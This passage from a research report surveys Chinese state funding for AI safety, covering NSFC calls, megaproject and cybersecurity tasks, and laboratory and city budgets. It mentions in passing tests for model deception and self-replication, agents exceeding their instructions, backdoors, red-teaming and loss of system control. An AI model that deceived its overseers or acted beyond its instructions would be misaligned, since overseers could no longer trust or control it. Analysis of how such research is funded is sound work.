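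Alignment appears in the third direction, alongside methods for recognizing AI-generated content across different settings and for testing models for unfairness and repairing it. On alignment, the NSFC asked for research on the principles of safety alignment, on aligning values and ethics, and on red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Only this alignment research belongs in category 1. As in the earlier call, the NSFC did not specify whose values it meant, so a project on political values could also qualify.

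Applicants had to choose one of the 12 directions but did not have to cover everything in it. A team could therefore win funding under the third direction to detect fake videos without doing any alignment research. The NSFC excluded anyone who had won an NSFC grant of 2 million yuan or more in 2024, which ruled out the leaders of that year's larger explainable AI projects. Applications had to include plans for open-source release and describe tests on Chinese hardware and software.

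The planned figures are slightly inconsistent. Ten grants at the upper average of 3 million yuan would total only 30 million, so spending the full 35 million within the stated averages would require at least 12 grants. If the money were divided evenly among the 12 directions, the governance strand would receive 8.75 million yuan over two years, including about 2.9 million for the direction that mentions alignment. The grants run until December 31, 2026.

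### Calls since then

We have found no NSFC call since November 2024 devoted to the safety of large models or agents. Our search is incomplete, because universities repost the calls piecemeal and some guides list many unrelated topics.

None of the ten topics that the NSFC listed for its information science department's 2025 "major projects" is AI safety. The NSFC planned to fund six of them, with up to 15 million yuan in direct costs for each, so a single project could cost five times as much as the whole generative AI call. The closest topic to AI safety would build the laws of physics into large models so that they reason more reliably about space and motion, with errors below 10 percent on key physical quantities. Another concerns detecting and blocking unauthorized satellite internet connections. The NSFC describes that project's purpose as information control, so it would go in category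 5 if it counted as AI research. The list also includes chip manufacturing, electronic waste and remote sensing.

Research on AI governance could plausibly fall under management science. The NSFC offered six major-project topics in that field for 2025, with four to be funded at up to 12 million yuan each. One topic, on low-carbon computing services, mentions security risks in the computing system but not in the models running on it. A smaller call, the NSFC's *2025年度国家自然科学基金委员会管理科学部专项项目指南* (2025), is about farm supply chains. It presents AI as a tool for making them more resilient, and one of its uses of *anquan* is in the phrase for food security.

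The NSFC also issues calls for AI for science outside the explainable AI program. Its *2025年度国家自然科学基金专项项目“材料科学模型驱动基础理论创新与前沿材料发现新方法”申请指南* (2025) invites researchers to build agents that autonomously read the literature, draw up research plans, and design new materials and manufacturing processes. The NSFC wants these agents to be able to evaluate themselves, but the task description includes no outside check on them. Research on overseeing autonomous agents would have been a natural fit for this call.

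A 2026 program on software that links people, machines and the physical world is closer to robustness. One of its three core questions is how to guarantee the quality of complex software whose behavior is not fully predictable. The usual proofs of correctness assume that a program does the same thing each time, so the NSFC wants a theory that combines logical certainty with probability. This is category 2 research, and its results could apply to AI systems, although the program covers software in general.

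Joint funds are the hardest part of the record to search, because the partners' needs shape the topics. The NSFC's *关于发布2025年度国家自然科学基金区域创新发展联合基金项目指南（第二批）的通告* (2025), a call co-financed by local governments, offers an average of 2.6 million yuan in direct costs over four years. Its first topics, listed for Guangzhou, concern fish muscle and a chicken parasite. The NSFC's corporate joint fund for 2026 begins with plastics research for the China National Petroleum Corporation and offers about 10 million yuan for each of its largest projects. An AI safety topic could be listed far down such a call, under a city or company, and someone who read only the titles of the calls would miss it.

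### What a call proves

A call shows that the NSFC wanted research on a topic and was willing to consider proposals. It is weaker evidence of what political leaders want, because scientists play a large part in choosing the topics. The NSFC's *关于征集2027年度信息科学领域重大项目立项建议的通告* (2026) explains the procedure for major projects in information science. Up to three researchers submit a suggestion together, and each may take part in only one a year. The department picks the best suggestions, an expert committee discusses and votes on them, and the department then writes the guide. If AI safety is missing from the 2025 list, the cause could be a lost vote or a lack of suggestions rather than official disapproval. The deadline for 2027 suggestions was September 21, 2026, so a safety topic could still appear in the next round.

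A topic listed in a call may not have been funded, and the guides often list more topics than planned grants. The explainable AI program planned about six "key support" grants for nine topics in 2025, and about five for seven topics in 2026. If the NSFC kept to these numbers, at least three topics in the first year and two in the second went without a grant. Reviewers may also prefer two strong proposals on one topic to a weak one on another, which would leave more topics unfunded.

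The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026), a summary of a comment by Rebecca Arcesati of the Berlin think tank MERICS, reports that many "funded projects" use generative AI in fields such as fusion energy and biomanufacturing. These topics match the 2026 explainable AI guide. The university posted the summary on March 18, two days before applications under that guide closed, so if the summary refers to this call, no projects had been funded yet. The summary's main observations, that the NSFC is pushing AI for science and that the individual sums are modest, are true of the guide.

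If each call's grants and money were split evenly among its directions, the 2024 *anquan* topic, the two directions in the generative AI call and the three in the data science call would together receive seven or eight grants and about 11.6 million yuan, or 1.6 million dollars. The two directions that mention alignment would account for 3.4 million yuan, not all of which would necessarily fund alignment work. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure for any one direction could be zero or several times higher. Call guides do not give the project titles, leaders or approved sums needed to calculate the real totals.

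### Grants that no thematic call lists

Most types of NSFC grant do not depend on such thematic calls. The NSFC's 2026 notice lists the types for which it accepted applications between March 1 and 20, including general grants, three classes of grants for young scientists, and awards for research groups. In much of this system the applicant chooses the subject, so a researcher can propose a project on deceptive models without waiting for a call on that topic.

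A newer type of grant might suit alignment research that divides reviewers. The NSFC's information science department invites proposals for "non-consensus" projects, which must be important, risky and too disputed to do well in ordinary review. Projects can receive 1 to 10 million yuan in direct costs over up to five years, with more money at later stages if the work goes well. The department sets no list of topics. The maximum is 20 times the size of a generative AI grant, so one large alignment award could exceed the even-split estimate for both alignment directions.

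Finding such grants requires searching project titles, which the public can do on the NSFC's online portal. The portal also allows searches by project leader, institution or application code, which marks the scientific field. Searches can start with codes beginning with F02 (computer science) and F06 (AI), because both special projects required them. The explainable AI program uses the code T01 for handling applications, and its applicants could add up to five field codes. Projects from the generative AI call were due to end in February 2025, so they should appear among completed projects well before those from the data science call.

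The search terms need as much care as the codes, since researchers write their own titles. Searching for *anquan* alone would also return projects on food security, and *duiqi* (对齐, "alignment") has an ordinary technical use. The 2024 explainable AI guide uses it for matching text with images and other data, and the 2026 guide uses it for matching pathology slides with diagnostic reports. *Kexin* ("trustworthy") has the same problem. Narrower phrases work better: "value alignment" (价值对齐), "safety alignment" (安全对齐), "red-teaming" (红队), "backdoor" (后门) and "data poisoning" (数据投毒). They will still miss a project on how models form internal goals if its title mentions only "learning dynamics".

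A title search therefore produces candidates that someone has to read about and classify, and the number of hits is not an estimate of spending. But the search could show that most safety grants came from outside the thematic calls. If those calls led to only seven or eight safety grants, a few dozen ordinary ones would outnumber them several times over. Each hit also gives a project number to look for in the funding lines of scientific papers.

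## Calls from the AI megaproject and ministry research programs

The AI megaproject provides much more money than the NSFC's thematic calls. The science ministry planned to spend between 472 and 870 million yuan in each of four rounds between 2018 and 2022. Two state cybersecurity programs also pay for work on protecting AI. Safety research is a small part of what these programs fund. Most of it concerns attacks, errors and model testing, and no task has alignment as its main subject.

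### The megaproject's calls

| Call | Tasks | State appropriation | Minimum matching funds per yuan | Project length | Tasks mainly about safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 16 | 870 million yuan | 1 for shared technologies, 2 for chips | 3 to 5 years | None |
| 2020 | 22 | 560 million yuan | 2 for shared technologies and applications, 1 for chips | 3 to 5 years | Verification (2.1), shared driving (2.3) |
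| 2021 | 21 | 534 million yuan | 2, or 4 for two farming tasks | 3 to 5 years | Data security and privacy (2.6) |
| 2022 | 16 | 472 million yuan | 2 for most applied tasks | Mostly 3 to 5 years | Legislation (5.6) |
| 2025, first batch | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 2026, first public batch | 6 | Not stated | 4 | 2 years | Scientific hallucination (4.1) |

The figures for the two oldest calls come from the science ministry's *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* and its *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2020年度项目申报指南*. Through 2022, the ministry required no matching funds for basic theory.

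The list probably has gaps. A notice from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Science and Technology, *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025), gives an application period of November 7 to 30 but no tasks or budget. There may also have been calls in 2019, 2023 or 2024 that are missing from the table. The words "first batch" in the 2025 and 2026 titles suggest that the megaproject office planned more batches.

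The planned appropriation fell by almost half between 2018 and 2022, but funding for safety research did not necessarily fall. The call with the largest budget has no task devoted to safety, while the smaller 2020 call has a large one. Only one task in the five guides has its own budget, the 2022 task for young scientists. The Ministry of Science and Technology set aside 40 million yuan for up to eight projects under that task, with a limit of 5 million yuan each. For the other tasks, the guides give only the number of projects, so safety's share of the funding can only be estimated.

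That number is often "one to two", which should usually mean one. From 2020 to 2022, the ministry would fund two projects on the same task only if the top two proposals had similar scores and clearly different technical approaches. It would then review both after a first stage and decide how to continue.

### Verification and attacks

The ministry's 2018 task on new neural networks covered adversarial attacks and *anquan* along with explainability, learning from few examples and self-organizing networks. Its stated goal was to widen the range of real problems that neural networks can solve. Teams had to cover the whole list, but they set their own targets, so they could easily make safety a minor part of the work.

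The 2020 guide has the only task in the series on the *anquan* of AI systems in general. Under the title "AI *anquan* theory and verification platform", the science ministry asked for three main kinds of research:

- Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system always has some property, for example that a controller can never reach a dangerous state.
- Automated testing generates inputs that may make a model fail, both when the tester can see inside the model and when the tester can't.
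- Certified robustness provides a guarantee that changes to an input, if they stay within a set limit, will not change the model's answer.

The ministry also wanted a certification procedure based on these methods that would cover a system's whole life cycle. The best code is "mixed, 2 and 3", because the proofs are for systems where a fault could be dangerous and much of the rest deals with malicious inputs.

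The targets are mostly about scale. The team had to verify at least three common types of deep learning model, each with at least a million parameters (the numbers a model learns). It had to support three kinds of hardware and produce three automated techniques for attack and defense. Its tests of defenses had to handle networks with around 100 million parameters and respond in close to real time.

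Those sizes were soon out of date. Two years later, the ministry's task on foundation models called for training at 100 billion parameters or more, 100,000 times the minimum for formal verification. A team could therefore have met every 2020 target without being able to prove anything about a large language model. But the verification task is partly about safety-critical systems, and proofs may be most useful for the small networks that steer a vehicle or a machine.

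The 2021 task on data security and privacy, which the earlier coding exercise put in category 3, is narrower. The Ministry of Science and Technology wanted the privacy methods to run on at least four common software frameworks, including the Chinese frameworks PaddlePaddle and MindSpore. For resistance to attack, it asked only that the result be "good", without giving a detection rate or a list of attacks to withstand, which would have left the assessors a lot of discretion.

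In another 2021 task, on causal reasoning, the ministry cites safety, robustness and explainability as reasons for the research. The idea is that a model which learns causes is less likely to rely on coincidences in its training data and should cope better when conditions change. The ministry planned up to four projects, with targets that include an open-source toolkit, trials in at least three large-scale settings, and better generalization and explainability, but no separate measure of safety. This is useful basic research for category 2, though most machine learning researchers would also want it to improve ordinary performance.

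### Safety aims without safety targets

The clearest mention of losing control of AI is in the first call, from 2018. The science ministry wanted methods that keep people "in the loop", meaning involved in a system's decisions, to avoid decision risks and "loss of system control" (系统失控). This task fits category 2 better than category 1 because the ministry attributed the danger to the limitations of AI technology. It apparently had in mind systems that are too brittle for their jobs, whereas alignment researchers worry more about a capable system with the wrong goal. The task's stated goal is to solve complex problems through two-way collaboration between people and machines, and it has no safety test attached.

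The same pattern appears in later guides, in tasks on agents. In 2021 the ministry included "safe interaction" in a task on training many agents by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards. Its targets are to train at least 1,000 agents together and to run more than 10 percent faster than leading software. A team could meet both targets even if its agents interacted unsafely.

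The megaproject office's 2026 guide plans more projects for building scientific agents than for any other task, with up to 18, compared with three for its hallucination task. The agents would propose hypotheses, design experiments and analyze results in nine areas, including chemistry, drug discovery and high-energy physics. They must complete at least 95 percent of their tasks, raise research efficiency by at least 200 percent, attract 30,000 users and contribute to five scientific breakthroughs. The research description mentions safe operation and constraints on what agents do while running, but none of the targets measures whether an agent stays within those constraints.

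The one partial exception is a 2020 task on swarms of at least 100 unmanned vehicles or similar machines. The ministry required at least three kinds of safety test but did not say what the swarm had to do to pass.

Some targets refer to trust but measure people's opinions. A 2022 task on collaboration between people and machines calls for a 20 percent rise in users' trust in the system. The 2020 task on driving shared between a human and a car requires drivers to rate the system at least eight out of ten for predictability and satisfaction. Trust might rise because a system has become more reliable, or only because it has become more pleasant to use, and a driver who trusts a car too much is a hazard. The shared driving task also has more direct measures, including how quickly the car works out a fail-safe response in an emergency, although the applicants supply the numbers. It is a borderline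 safety task for that reason.

The ministry's 2022 guide requires a statistically significant 20 percent gain in the trustworthiness of foundation models but does not define trustworthiness. Up to eight teams would have one year each, after which the ministry would renew the best of them based on common tests on a designated platform. Those tests may have supplied a definition, but outsiders can't tell from the guide.

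For the legal researchers in the 2022 task on trustworthy AI, success is largely a matter of volume. They had to:

- check how well at least ten existing legal regimes apply to AI;
- build a system for identifying at least three kinds of product risk;
- assess the legal environment of at least two industries;
- run at least five experiments in social governance;
- produce at least 20 legislative proposals, technical standards and reports.

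A team could do all of this without changing any laws, which is normal for this kind of research. This was the only application task that year for which the ministry required no matching funds, presumably because few companies would pay for it.

### The 2026 hallucination task

The 2026 guide covers AI for science, and its only safety task is on the same subject. The office wants a toolkit that detects and repairs a model's scientific errors. For each error, the toolkit would give the location, the evidence and a patch. The office also mentions hallucinations that grow as several agents pass work to one another, which checks on a single answer could miss.

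Besides the targets described earlier for fake citations and data sources, the megaproject office requires at least 80 percent accuracy in spotting outdated knowledge. The toolkit must detect and repair known hallucinations and other listed risks with at least 90 percent accuracy. After repair, the share of workable plans must rise by at least 15 percent, with no loss of the model's general ability. Teams must also build a benchmark covering at least ten specialist fields and use the toolkit in three areas of research.

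These are the only targets in the five guides that call for a measured fall in how often a model fails. The central target, a drop of at least 15 percent in the average hallucination rate, could mean 15 percent of the starting rate or 15 percentage points. A model that invents something in 20 percent of its answers would have to get down to 17 percent under the first reading and 5 percent under the second. The guide sets no starting rate and names no model, so the choice of baseline could decide whether a team succeeds.

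The office also asks for 90 percent accuracy in repairs but only a 15 percent fall in hallucinations, which is odd. A plausible explanation is that the 90 percent target covers known types of error, while most errors in daily use will be of uncatalogued types. If so, the office has modest expectations of the technology.

The three projects would run as a "horse race", so fewer than three may receive money for the full two years.

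### The missing total

All four of the science ministry's guides from 2018 to 2022 gave a total for planned spending, which at least set an upper limit on what the state planned to spend on any safety task. The office's 2026 guide gives no total, so it provides no such limit.

Restricted access doesn't explain the change. The ministry marked its 2022 guide as visible only to registered users of the national research platform, yet the guide includes the total. The ministry's *“先进计算与新兴软件”重点专项2023年度项目申报指南*, a login-only guide for research on advanced computing and software, also gives a total: 597 million yuan for 18 tasks.

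The AI program's new status better explains the missing sums. By 2026 it was a National Science and Technology Major Project with its own office. A call from the cybersecurity major project, which has the same status, also omits the sums. The science ministry still announces totals for some other calls. Its 2026 call for strategic international cooperation, for example, offers about 443 million yuan. But two guides are too few to establish a rule, and the office may simply not have fixed an amount for the first batch, which is only part of a year's funding.

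The international total is of little use as a figure for AI because it covers nine fields, and even its AI projects need not concern safety. According to NYU Shanghai, an international project with no more than 4 million yuan in central funding does not count toward the limits on megaproject grants. A safety researcher with a megaproject grant could therefore add a small joint project with foreign colleagues.

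The only financial information left in the 2026 guide is the matching ratio. Central money can cover at most a fifth of a project's budget, down from a third for the 2020 verification task. A university group would probably need a company, a large laboratory or a local government behind it to raise at least four yuan for every one from the central government. It would also have to arrange this quickly, since NYU Shanghai's notice of June 17, 2026 gives a deadline of July 16 for the final version of the application. In 2021, the Ministry of Science and Technology allowed at least 50 days for a preliminary application of about 3,000 characters, and finalists wrote the full version later.

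These terms favor teams that already have a product and a partner. That makes some sense for a toolkit that has to work inside a larger system within two years. It would be a poor way to fund exploratory alignment research, and the 2026 guide includes no such research.

### Securing AI and using AI for security

Some state funding for protecting AI goes through cybersecurity programs. These programs are easy to misread because many of their AI tasks use AI to protect something else or to monitor people.

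The National Key Research and Development Program on cyberspace security governance had 366 million yuan for 26 tasks in 2022. The Ministry of Science and Technology required at least one yuan of matching funds per yuan of state money, except for basic research. An undated guide for the third batch of the newer cybersecurity major project lists ten tasks but no funding amounts. Its matching ratios range from 1:1 to 4:1. The table shows the tasks from the two guides that are most relevant to AI.

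| Guide and task | Purpose | A main target | Minimum matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, distributed learning (1.1) | Securing AI | Detect over 98% of attacks | None |
| 2022, algorithm assessment (2.8) | Securing AI | Detect at least 100 attack methods with 90% accuracy | 1 to 1 |
| 2022, recommendation algorithms (2.19) | Content control | Monitor at least 10 groups of users | 1 to 1 |
| 2022, online identities (1.2) | AI for security | Identify people from several kinds of data with 85% accuracy | None |
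| Third batch, cloud computing (3.7) | Mainly securing AI | Spot and block abnormal model behavior with over 90% accuracy | 1.12 to 1 |
| Third batch, confidential computing (3.9) | Mainly securing AI | Run models of at least 7 billion parameters privately | 1.2 to 1 |
| Third batch, software supply chains (3.3) | AI for security | Find component flaws with 90% accuracy | 4 to 1 |
| Third batch, software proofs (3.8) | AI for security | Have a language model prove at least 30% of theorems | 1 to 1 |

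Only two of the 26 tasks in the 2022 guide are mainly about securing AI. The one on distributed learning resembles the megaproject's privacy task from the year before but is much easier to assess. The researchers must state their assumptions about the attacker and systematically analyze the system's security. Training that resists tampering and theft may reduce accuracy by at most 5 percent, and working on encrypted data by at most 3 percent.

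The task on algorithm assessment was more ambitious. The ministry wanted to know why algorithms are vulnerable, how to find backdoors in data and how to stop people from reverse-engineering a model. It also wanted a sandbox, an isolated environment for monitoring an algorithm's risks from data collection to its decisions. The sandbox would run on a Chinese supercomputer capable of 1,000 petaflops, or a quintillion calculations per second. The finished system would monitor at least 80 percent of algorithms in "key fields" and have branches in at least three provinces.

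This looks like infrastructure for a regulator as much as research, and the ministry says it serves the state's governance of online algorithms. The main code is Category 3 because most targets concern attacks, and the secondary code is Category 2 because the team must also detect defects. The guide does not specify which fields are key, and we can't tell from the plan alone whether anyone built the system.

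The targets of the task on recommendation algorithms suggest that it is about monitoring and influencing users rather than AI safety. A keyword search would still treat it as AI safety because its title also includes *anquan* assessment. The team must sort at least 3 million users of two Chinese platforms into detailed groups, including minors and workers in special professions, whom the ministry wants to monitor. It must track in real time what these groups read and watch, and follow the spread of harmful information and of "positive energy", an official phrase for uplifting content. It must also steer users toward material outside their preferences, with an exposure rate of at least 30 percent.

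Part of this could protect users, because the team has to recognize such steering with at least 80 percent accuracy, and a regulator could use that ability against a manipulative platform. But the same system would help the state promote its own content, and the monitoring targets have no obvious connection to faults in the algorithm, so Category 4 is the best code.

AI is only a tool in several other tasks. Young scientists could apply for 2 million yuan to link online identities with real people and infer hidden relationships among them. Another team would collect scientific and technical intelligence from at least 200 public sources in China and abroad. A similar megaproject task from 2020, on social risk, calls for at least 100 algorithms fed by 100,000 public information sources in more than 20 languages. All of these tasks belong in category 5. Much of the rest of the 2022 cybersecurity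 guide covers subjects such as domain names, encryption chips and weather satellites, where AI is marginal or absent.

The third-batch guide of the cybersecurity major project deals with large models more directly. One team would run and adjust large models using confidential computing, in which a processor handles data in a sealed-off area that even the server's owner can't read. Two others would build protection for cloud AI services, including encrypted training and detection of attempts to steal a model's parameters. This protection must work against "malicious" participants, who break the rules of a shared computation, and against those who follow the rules but try to learn secrets. Protection against malicious participants may reduce accuracy by no more than 1 percent and must make answers take less than five times as long.

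This is valuable security research, especially for preventing model theft. It doesn't make the model's behavior safer, because encryption protects a model whether or not it is dangerous. The target for blocking abnormal behavior by large models may be an exception. It might cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, but the guide doesn't define "abnormal", and the neighboring targets are about data leaks. I would not count this target as alignment research without seeing a task agreement.

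The deep-space network task in the same guide includes a little protection for AI on spacecraft, for example against attacks that drain energy during training. Most of the task concerns communications, so category 3 should be a secondary code at most.

Two tasks use AI for security. One would use language models to help write rules for finding software flaws, and the other would use them to help prove that ordinary programs are correct. The flaw-finding system would undergo a trial at the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency. The proof task could indirectly benefit AI, because models run on operating systems and other software that attackers can exploit. But its targets concern that software, so counting it as AI safety would mean counting most of cybersecurity as well.

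Teams that secure AI also need less matching funding in this program than in the AI megaproject. They must raise slightly more than one yuan for each yuan of state money, while the megaproject's hallucination teams must raise four. This gives researchers whose work could fit either program a reason to describe it as cybersecurity.

### What "public" implies

The full title of the 2026 AI guide refers to "public projects" (公开项目), which may mean that the megaproject also has projects it does not advertise. This inference depends on what "public" means.

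"Public" could mean that the work is open to competition, rather than assigned by the state to a chosen institution, or that it is unclassified. It doesn't mean that anyone can read the guide, since NYU Shanghai gives its faculty the full text only after they log in or ask for it.

The cybersecurity guide supports reading "public class" (公开类) as "unclassified". The label is in the guide's title, and each task has a line reading "project secrecy level: public". Open competition among applicants is covered on a separate line. If the AI office uses the label in the same way, it probably has a class for classified projects as well. The AI guide weakly supports this reading because it describes five of the six tasks as open competitions but uses only the term "horse race" for the hallucination task, which is still a "public project". Classified AI research would also fit the megaproject's goal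 of wider use in national defense.

Notices from other programs weaken this inference. A 2025 notice for the oil and gas megaproject also refers to "public projects", so the word "public" does not indicate military content and may be routine. The NSFC's 2026 notice for the brain science megaproject omits the word from its title, perhaps because that program has no classified projects or because its managers write titles differently. The AI guides from 2018 to 2022 also lacked the word, but its later addition does not prove that the secrecy is new.

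There is better evidence that the program includes work outside this list, secret or not. The winning teams in 2026 must connect their results to an operating system for scientific agents, a central data collection point, and a "safe and trustworthy service platform" for scientific discovery, none of which is among the six tasks. The office allows for the data collection point not being ready in time, so someone else must be responsible for it. The lead body could be building these components itself, or the money could come from the 2025 batch or from assigned projects.

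The hallucination toolkit is one component of that safety platform. The others might include controls on scientific agents, or only software for logging and access. The megaproject's current safety work therefore includes at least the listed task, but the guide gives no basis for guessing how much more there is.

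## Laboratory accounts and city funding in Shanghai and Beijing

Laboratory accounts could reveal safety spending that doesn't appear in calls for proposals. But the best-known laboratories also build large models, so their total budgets don't show how much went to safety. City calls involve less money and are easier to interpret. In a 2025 call that Shanghai's science commission issued jointly with Shanghai AI Laboratory, at most 1 million of the 9.75 million yuan was for a topic that mentions *anquan* risks.

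### Four laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory, which opened in 2020, builds and tests large models. IAPS describes it as government-backed and says its main aims are to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical breakthroughs, with safety not among its stated priorities. The term "government-backed" does not specify the laboratory's legal form or the state's share of its budget. The laboratory also appears to operate as the Shanghai AI Innovation Center (上海人工智能创新中心), so its procurement notices may appear under either name.

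The laboratory's safety work is easier to document than its finances. OpenCompass, its widely used platform for comparing models, includes two safety tests written by other groups: TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model answers truthfully, and Adversarial GLUE, which checks whether it still understands text altered to fool it. The laboratory's own SALAD-Bench covers toxic text, help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and manipulation. Its FLAMES benchmark tests value alignment in Chinese, and part of the morality section draws on Chinese values such as harmony. Anyone classifying FLAMES would have to read the questions to separate ordinary alignment from political value alignment.

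In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk management framework for advanced AI. It sets "red lines" for outcomes that developers must not allow and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings. A companion report covers tests for deception, self-replication and other dangers, which is clearly category 1 work. The payroll and computing bill of the laboratory's Center for Safe and Trustworthy AI would be a much better basis for an estimate than the whole laboratory's budget.

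The Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) was founded in 2018 with support from the city and the science ministry. It also develops advanced models. According to IAPS, senior figures at BAAI, including Huang Tiejun and Zhang Hongjiang, have expressed concern about extreme risks, and BAAI has done some technical work on them. But IAPS thinks BAAI's most significant contribution is probably to international cooperation. BAAI has held safety forums at its annual conference, with foreign speakers such as Stuart Russell and Victoria Krakovna, and is closely involved in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where Chinese and Western scientists have signed joint warnings. These activities may matter a great deal for policy, but they probably cost little compared with training a model, and most of the cost is not research spending.

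Both laboratories belong to CnAISDA and have tested models for safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes tests by the association's members that range from checking for output the government considers harmful to China's image to checking for advice on making dangerous chemicals. It adds that the quality and nature of the tests are sometimes unclear. Even an exact figure for a laboratory's spending on "safety evaluation" could therefore include both content control and research on catastrophic misuse.

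Only part of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's spending would be technical research, because governance includes policy and ethics. The institute's head, Zeng Yi, is also a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. If other staff also have a second employer, the academy may pay for work that appears under the institute's name.

The academy's AI safety laboratory is at its Institute of Computing Technology, and its name seems to have changed. Papers by its researchers listed it as the CAS Key Laboratory of AI Safety in 2024 and as the State Key Laboratory of AI Safety in 2025. The new name suggests that the laboratory was promoted from academy to national level, which could bring operating money from the central government, though affiliation lines are weak evidence of when this happened or on what terms. Counting every paper with this affiliation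 as safety research would inflate the total, because the group includes web search specialists and some of its papers are about document retrieval.

### What public accounts include

Shanghai publishes a detailed science budget, but any city funding for Shanghai AI Laboratory is hard to identify in it. The Shanghai Science and Technology Commission's 2025 budget is 7.18 billion yuan, including 6.16 billion from the city treasury. It covers the commission's headquarters and 26 subordinate units, which do not include the laboratory. The laboratory could still receive city money as project funding. The commission planned to spend about 6.2 billion yuan on projects and less than 1 billion on its units' basic running costs.

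The main tables divide the money by function, not by recipient. Three of the largest lines are 1.59 billion yuan for "high technology research", 1.19 billion for "special technology foundations" and 1.19 billion for "special basic research". A payment to the AI laboratory could be in any of these lines or in another department's budget. The treasury's contribution rose by 687 million yuan from 2024, but the commission attributes this mainly to a government reorganization that changed the commission's responsibilities, so growth in the total does not indicate growing support for AI research.

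The commission gives far more detail about its own units. It budgeted 15.8 million yuan for electricity, water and gas at the city's science, natural history and astronomy museums, which is more than the total for the first phase of its joint call with the AI laboratory. It also explains the renovation of a training college dormitory in enough detail to mention leaking walls.

Whether a laboratory publishes its budget depends more on its legal status than on how sensitive its research is. The Shanghai Center for Brain Science and Brain-Inspired Technology, like Shanghai AI Laboratory, is a "new-type R&D institution". It has its own legal personality and takes on major national and city research tasks. But it is also a fully funded public institution under the science commission, so it publishes a separate budget with tables of income, spending and staff costs. If Shanghai AI Laboratory had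 the same status, outsiders would know how much the city gave it each year, though they would still have to work out the share for safety.

The Beijing municipal science commission's final accounts for 2025 are the obvious place to look for payments to BAAI or the safety institute. They record actual spending and include a performance evaluation section where officials may discuss individual programs. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' final accounts are a less promising source for the computing institute's laboratory, because they cover the whole academy and the laboratory is only part of one institute. The institute's own accounts or the laboratory's task agreements would be more useful.

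Procurement notices could supplement these accounts, but they have their own bias towards equipment. They clearly record server purchases but omit salaries, such as that of a researcher who designs tests for deception. Because most servers can be used by any team in the building, an estimate from these notices would be most accurate for the spending that is hardest to assign to safety.

### Shanghai's joint call

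On April 30, 2025, the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission and Shanghai AI Laboratory issued a call for basic research on large models, *2025年上海市“通用人工智能大模型”基础研究专项指南（第一批）*. It covered nine technical directions, with funding for up to two projects of 500,000 yuan in each. Another direction offered up to three grants of at most 250,000 yuan to study how well the program was managed. The projects ran from July 1, 2025 to June 30, 2026.

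| Subject | Technical directions | Maximum first-phase funding |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, video and training data | 3 | 3 million yuan |
| Self-improving models and planning by agents | 2 | 2 million yuan |
| Robots | 2 | 2 million yuan |
| Models with traceable knowledge | 1 | 1 million yuan |
| Detection of AI-generated content | 1 | 1 million yuan |
| Management of the program | None | 0.75 million yuan |

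The detection direction is the only one with an explicit *anquan* purpose. The commission wanted methods that could detect generated text, images and other media, even when the material was unfamiliar or someone was trying to evade detection, and methods that could trace content to the model that produced it. This research doesn't fit neatly into the five categories because it deals with how people use a model's output and doesn't change the model's behavior. Category 4 is the closest if regulators use the tools to enforce content rules. The work on resisting evasion could justify category 3 as a secondary code.

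The direction on traceable knowledge belongs in category 2, although it does not use the word *anquan*. The commission asked researchers to design models that can link a statement to the information behind it, partly by storing knowledge in an external memory. If this worked, users could check a doubtful answer against its source. The commission presented the research as a remedy for poor explainability and required only one demonstration, on either a general or a specialized task.

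Three other directions would make AI systems more autonomous, with no matching research on supervising them. They covered robots that explore their surroundings and teach themselves new skills, models that change through continual learning and interaction with other models, and agents that carry out long tasks with a "higher level" of autonomy. Together these directions could receive 3 million yuan in the first phase, three times the maximum for content detection. The agents direction mentions robustness, but only as a property of the training method. Alignment researchers worry about systems that keep learning after release because tests before release may not predict their later behavior, and this call would have been a sensible place to study that problem.

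Shanghai AI Laboratory acted partly as the funder. Applicants had to deliver paper applications to its offices and follow its budget rules. After the review, the laboratory negotiated the form of the results, the targets and the test methods with each winning team, and a team that could not reach an agreement lost the grant. Because the targets were negotiated later, this call contains hardly any numerical ones, unlike the ministry's calls. During the negotiations, the laboratory could have added safety tests to a project on agents or removed the difficult parts of a project on content detection, and neither change would appear in the call.

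These terms suggest that the money passed through the laboratory's accounts. If it did, adding the laboratory's budget to the city's project funding would count it twice. The call also shows that some of the laboratory's spending may support researchers elsewhere, so dividing its total budget by its headcount could overstate the cost per employee.

Shanghai has other channels for this kind of research, but safety is not prominent in the ones examined here. The first topics in the science commission's 2025 call for new key laboratories are optical computing, embodied intelligence (AI that controls a robot or other physical machine) and public health data. The embodied intelligence laboratory is to work on agents for uses including industry, emergency response and hazardous jobs. Failures there could injure people, but the research description does not mention preventing such failures.

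### Beijing's joint funds

Beijing's closest equivalent in the public record is a set of small funds that the Beijing Natural Science Foundation runs with city districts and companies. The foundation's first 2026 guide lists 79 information technology topics, and its second lists another 70. On a generous reading of the titles, seven of the 149 concern the safety or security of AI.

| Fund and batch | Topic | Likely category | Listed amount |
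|---|---|---|---|
| Fengtai, first | Interfaces and risk defense for power-sector models | 3 | None |
| Shunyi, first | Attack and defense for embodied AI | 3 | None |
| Economic-Technological Development Area, first | *Anquan* perception and self-defense for humanoid robots | 3 | None |
| Economic-Technological Development Area, first | *Anquan* testing for humanoid robots | 2 | None |
| City sub-center, first | Highly reliable agents for professional uses | 2 | 3 million yuan over 3 years |
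| Haidian, second | Recognizing content that breaks *anquan* rules on devices | 4 or 5 | 1 million yuan over 2 years |
| Haidian, second | *Anquan* verification of industrial control agents | Mixed, 2 and 3 | None |

The power-sector topic is based on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. A model that can operate equipment through such a connection can do more damage than one that only answers questions, and this practical concern also motivates the topic on industrial control agents. The content topic is harder to classify because its title does not specify whether the software would check a model's output (category 4) or what people write and view (category 5).

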